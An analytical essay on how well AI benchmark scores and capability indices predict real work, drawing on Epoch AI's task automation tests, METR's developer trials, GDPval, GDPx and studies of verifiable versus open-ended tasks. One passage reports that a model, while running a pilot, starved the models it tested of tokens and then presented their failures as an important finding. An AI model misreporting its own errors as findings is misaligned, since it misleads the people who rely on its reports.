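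A defender of general scores can accept the objection and argue that the scores are still useful for prediction. Shoe size is a good way to guess which of two children, aged five and eleven, reads better. Likewise, someone choosing between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 will be right to pick the one with higher scores, whatever causes the correlation. But when a developer trains a model hard for a few tests, its scores on them stop predicting how well it does on everything else, and a factor that depends on broad training effort doesn't show that this has happened.

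### Rivals of the same generation

Most people who consult a benchmark want to choose between current models, which are much closer in capability than models from different years. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of 1.25 units. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another.

A narrower range weakens correlations, as with bar scores among licensed lawyers. Suppose two tests depend equally on ability, which has variance $V$ across all models, and each test adds noise with variance $N$. The correlation between them is

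$$r = \frac{V}{V+N}.$$

If $r$ is 0.8 across all models, the noise has a quarter of the variance of ability. Now take a group of rivals whose abilities are only a fifth as spread out. The variance of their abilities is $V/25$, the noise is unchanged, and the correlation falls to

$$\frac{1/25}{1/25 + 1/4} \approx 0.14.$$

Only the set of models being compared has changed. The invented table shows an extreme case. Coding and law scores have a correlation of 0.82 across all five models, but the ranking of models B, C and D on law is the reverse of their ranking on coding.

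Results in law are mixed. Among recent models, LegalBench scores agreed fairly well with scores on Harvey's legal documents but not with scores on legal research.

Much of what the one-factor model counts as noise is real skill at a particular kind of work. Adding more tests is the usual remedy for noise, and it helps reveal small differences in ability if the noise is mostly luck. But a composite score also averages out specific skills, such as the legal research a law firm needs.

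### What goes into an index

Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On narrower versions of the index, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

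By October 23, the same two models had overall scores of 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Such an index is an estimate from whatever results exist, so a lead of two or three points should not count for much. Mantell and Stewart advise caution about Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in particular, because some of its scores are based on only a few tests.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. Their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and their benchmarks often lack realism.

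Factor analysis can't detect a skill that none of the benchmarks test. If every benchmark supplies the question, for example, the analysis can't show whether models ask good questions. One could add a test of that skill, and Ho and colleagues note that their method lets users choose or reweight the benchmarks. But someone has to build the test first, and tests of judgment are the hardest to build. Until then, anyone defending the index has to assume that the missing skill improves along with the others.

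### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested that assumption on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the same standards they apply to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would have. Each model attempted each task once, without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each.

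Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the report met most of the criteria for format and analysis, a reader who trusted it would have been worse off than with no report.

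The index was a good guide to the October leaders, which were three points apart on it and tied on Epoch AI's tasks. It was a poorer guide to the next pair. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks and Fable 82%. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

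How much weight can a gap of 17 points bear? Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. On a test with 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of the average difference would be

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5$$

points, and a 95% interval would run from about zero to 34. So Fable is probably better at this work, but the true gap could be small. Six models are also too few to measure how well the index predicts work in general. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 before it is significant at the usual 5% level.

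No model met the standard on any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is reasonable for tracking what is left to automate, but it makes the results understate how much of the job AI can already do.

The test also reflects one small research organisation, whose staff chose the tasks and set the standard. A new employee would get comments on a first draft, but the models didn't. Still, the test includes steps that the benchmarks behind the index mostly skip, such as deciding which finding matters. According to Hong, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

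GDPx, a larger test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the opposite order for the two leaders. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 had also ranked low on Vals AI's version of Harvey's legal tasks. When two models nearly tie on a general index, either may still be clearly better at a particular job.

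### Developers with and without AI

Epoch AI's models worked alone, but most people who use AI at work stay involved. METR studied this kind of use in early 2025, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

When the developers could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer (95% interval about 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

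The models of the time did well on coding benchmarks, but those scores did not predict the trial's result. The trial and the benchmarks measured different things. A benchmark task usually comes with a complete description and automatic tests. The developers in the trial knew their projects well enough to work quickly without help, and they had to read and correct the AI's code until it met the project's standards. Developers new to the same code might have saved time.

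METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, estimated a speedup instead. Developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither interval rules out no effect.

METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the tasks on which AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. Such a trial needs people willing to give up AI half the time, and fewer people are willing as models improve.

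The two results fit the idea that higher benchmark scores eventually lead to faster work, but they don't show how much faster work gets for a given rise in score. Nobody could have predicted the size or even the direction of the 2025 effect from a benchmark. The developers' own impressions were no more reliable, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

### Two broad tests of paid work

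A benchmark can sample work more broadly instead of relying on narrow scores to generalise. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover most of the activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Like the bar examiners, its developers began with a description of the work and chose tasks to match it.

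In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models were improving roughly linearly and that the best models' output was approaching experts' in quality. Models have improved a great deal since.

The Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work from the same period, gave very different results. It consists of freelance projects, many of them in multimedia, that take people several days. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reported top scores below 5%, even after testers improved a set-up that had probably held the models back. A model could therefore seem nearly as good as a professional or almost useless, depending on which sample of paid work the tester used.

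The length of the projects and the need to handle video, sound and design files explain part of the difference. The scoring rule also matters, because a freelance project counts only if the client would accept it, and a client may reject a report that is nearly as good as an expert's.

Even these tests leave out much of what a job involves. Epoch AI describes the tasks in such benchmarks as well-defined and fairly self-contained. It expects high scores to mean that people will delegate more of their work to AI, not that whole jobs will disappear. GDPval covers a broad range of an occupation's activities, but presents each one as a fully specified assignment.

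Designers of a broad benchmark must also choose which fields to include. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and for GDPx they instead chose fields in which they expect the best models to have the most effect. Although both can be called tests of economic value, GDPx is more useful for following the most advanced models, and GDPval for asking about work as a whole.

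### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a general explanation for results like these. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. If they are right, benchmark scores will become steadily worse guides to open-ended work, because most benchmarks need answers that a program can check.

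Their own evidence comes from a project called CRUX, in which they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. *TASTE* found that newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between research proposals, which fits the same view. Hong and colleagues also found that models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at tasks that involve judgment.

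There is little doubt that a gap exists between narrow scores and broad performance. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because that requires at least two measurements of each kind of task on comparable scales. A rejected paper provides only one measurement, and a yes-or-no result can hide progress, since reviewers would reject a paper that was much better than last year's but still not good enough. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should help.

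A gap in scores can also widen when there is only one ability and it grows steadily. On Ho and colleagues' curve with a slope of 3, for example, this can happen if open-ended tasks are just harder, with a difficulty of 3 instead of 2.

| Capability | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 4.7% | 45.3 |
| 2.5 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 63.6 |
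| 3.0 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 45.3 |
| 4.0 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.5 |

At 0.55 units a year, the gap would grow for nearly three years and then start to close. Someone measuring it when capability had reached 2.5 would find that it had widened throughout the record, and might reasonably but wrongly expect it to keep widening. The claim means more than "open-ended tasks are harder" only if models fall further and further behind what their general capability would predict.

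The difficulty of the tasks compared matters just as much. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, in which success is perfectly verifiable. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Its score of 65% on Epoch AI's office work looks like a weakness in open-ended tasks when compared with the 98%, but like a strength when compared with the 17%.

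Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at both kinds of task together. In Kwa and colleagues' results up to early 2025, models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, though a program could score both kinds. On Epoch AI's work, the best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which would be very fast progress if the two rounds were equally hard. Earlier, in February, a researcher at Epoch AI had tried to hand over a few tasks, and AI failed all of them.

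Verifiability may also be the wrong way to divide tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. Success is a measured gain in performance, so the agents could check their progress much as they can on RE-Bench. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the published method's gain.

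That poor result on a verifiable task suggests that a clear score helps most when an agent can reach a good solution through small improvements, and much less when it first has to find a new idea. The evidence comes from a single published method, and a different one might have been easier to rediscover. But if novelty is the main obstacle, models should also do well on open-ended work that follows a familiar pattern, such as a routine letter to a client, even though no program can score it.
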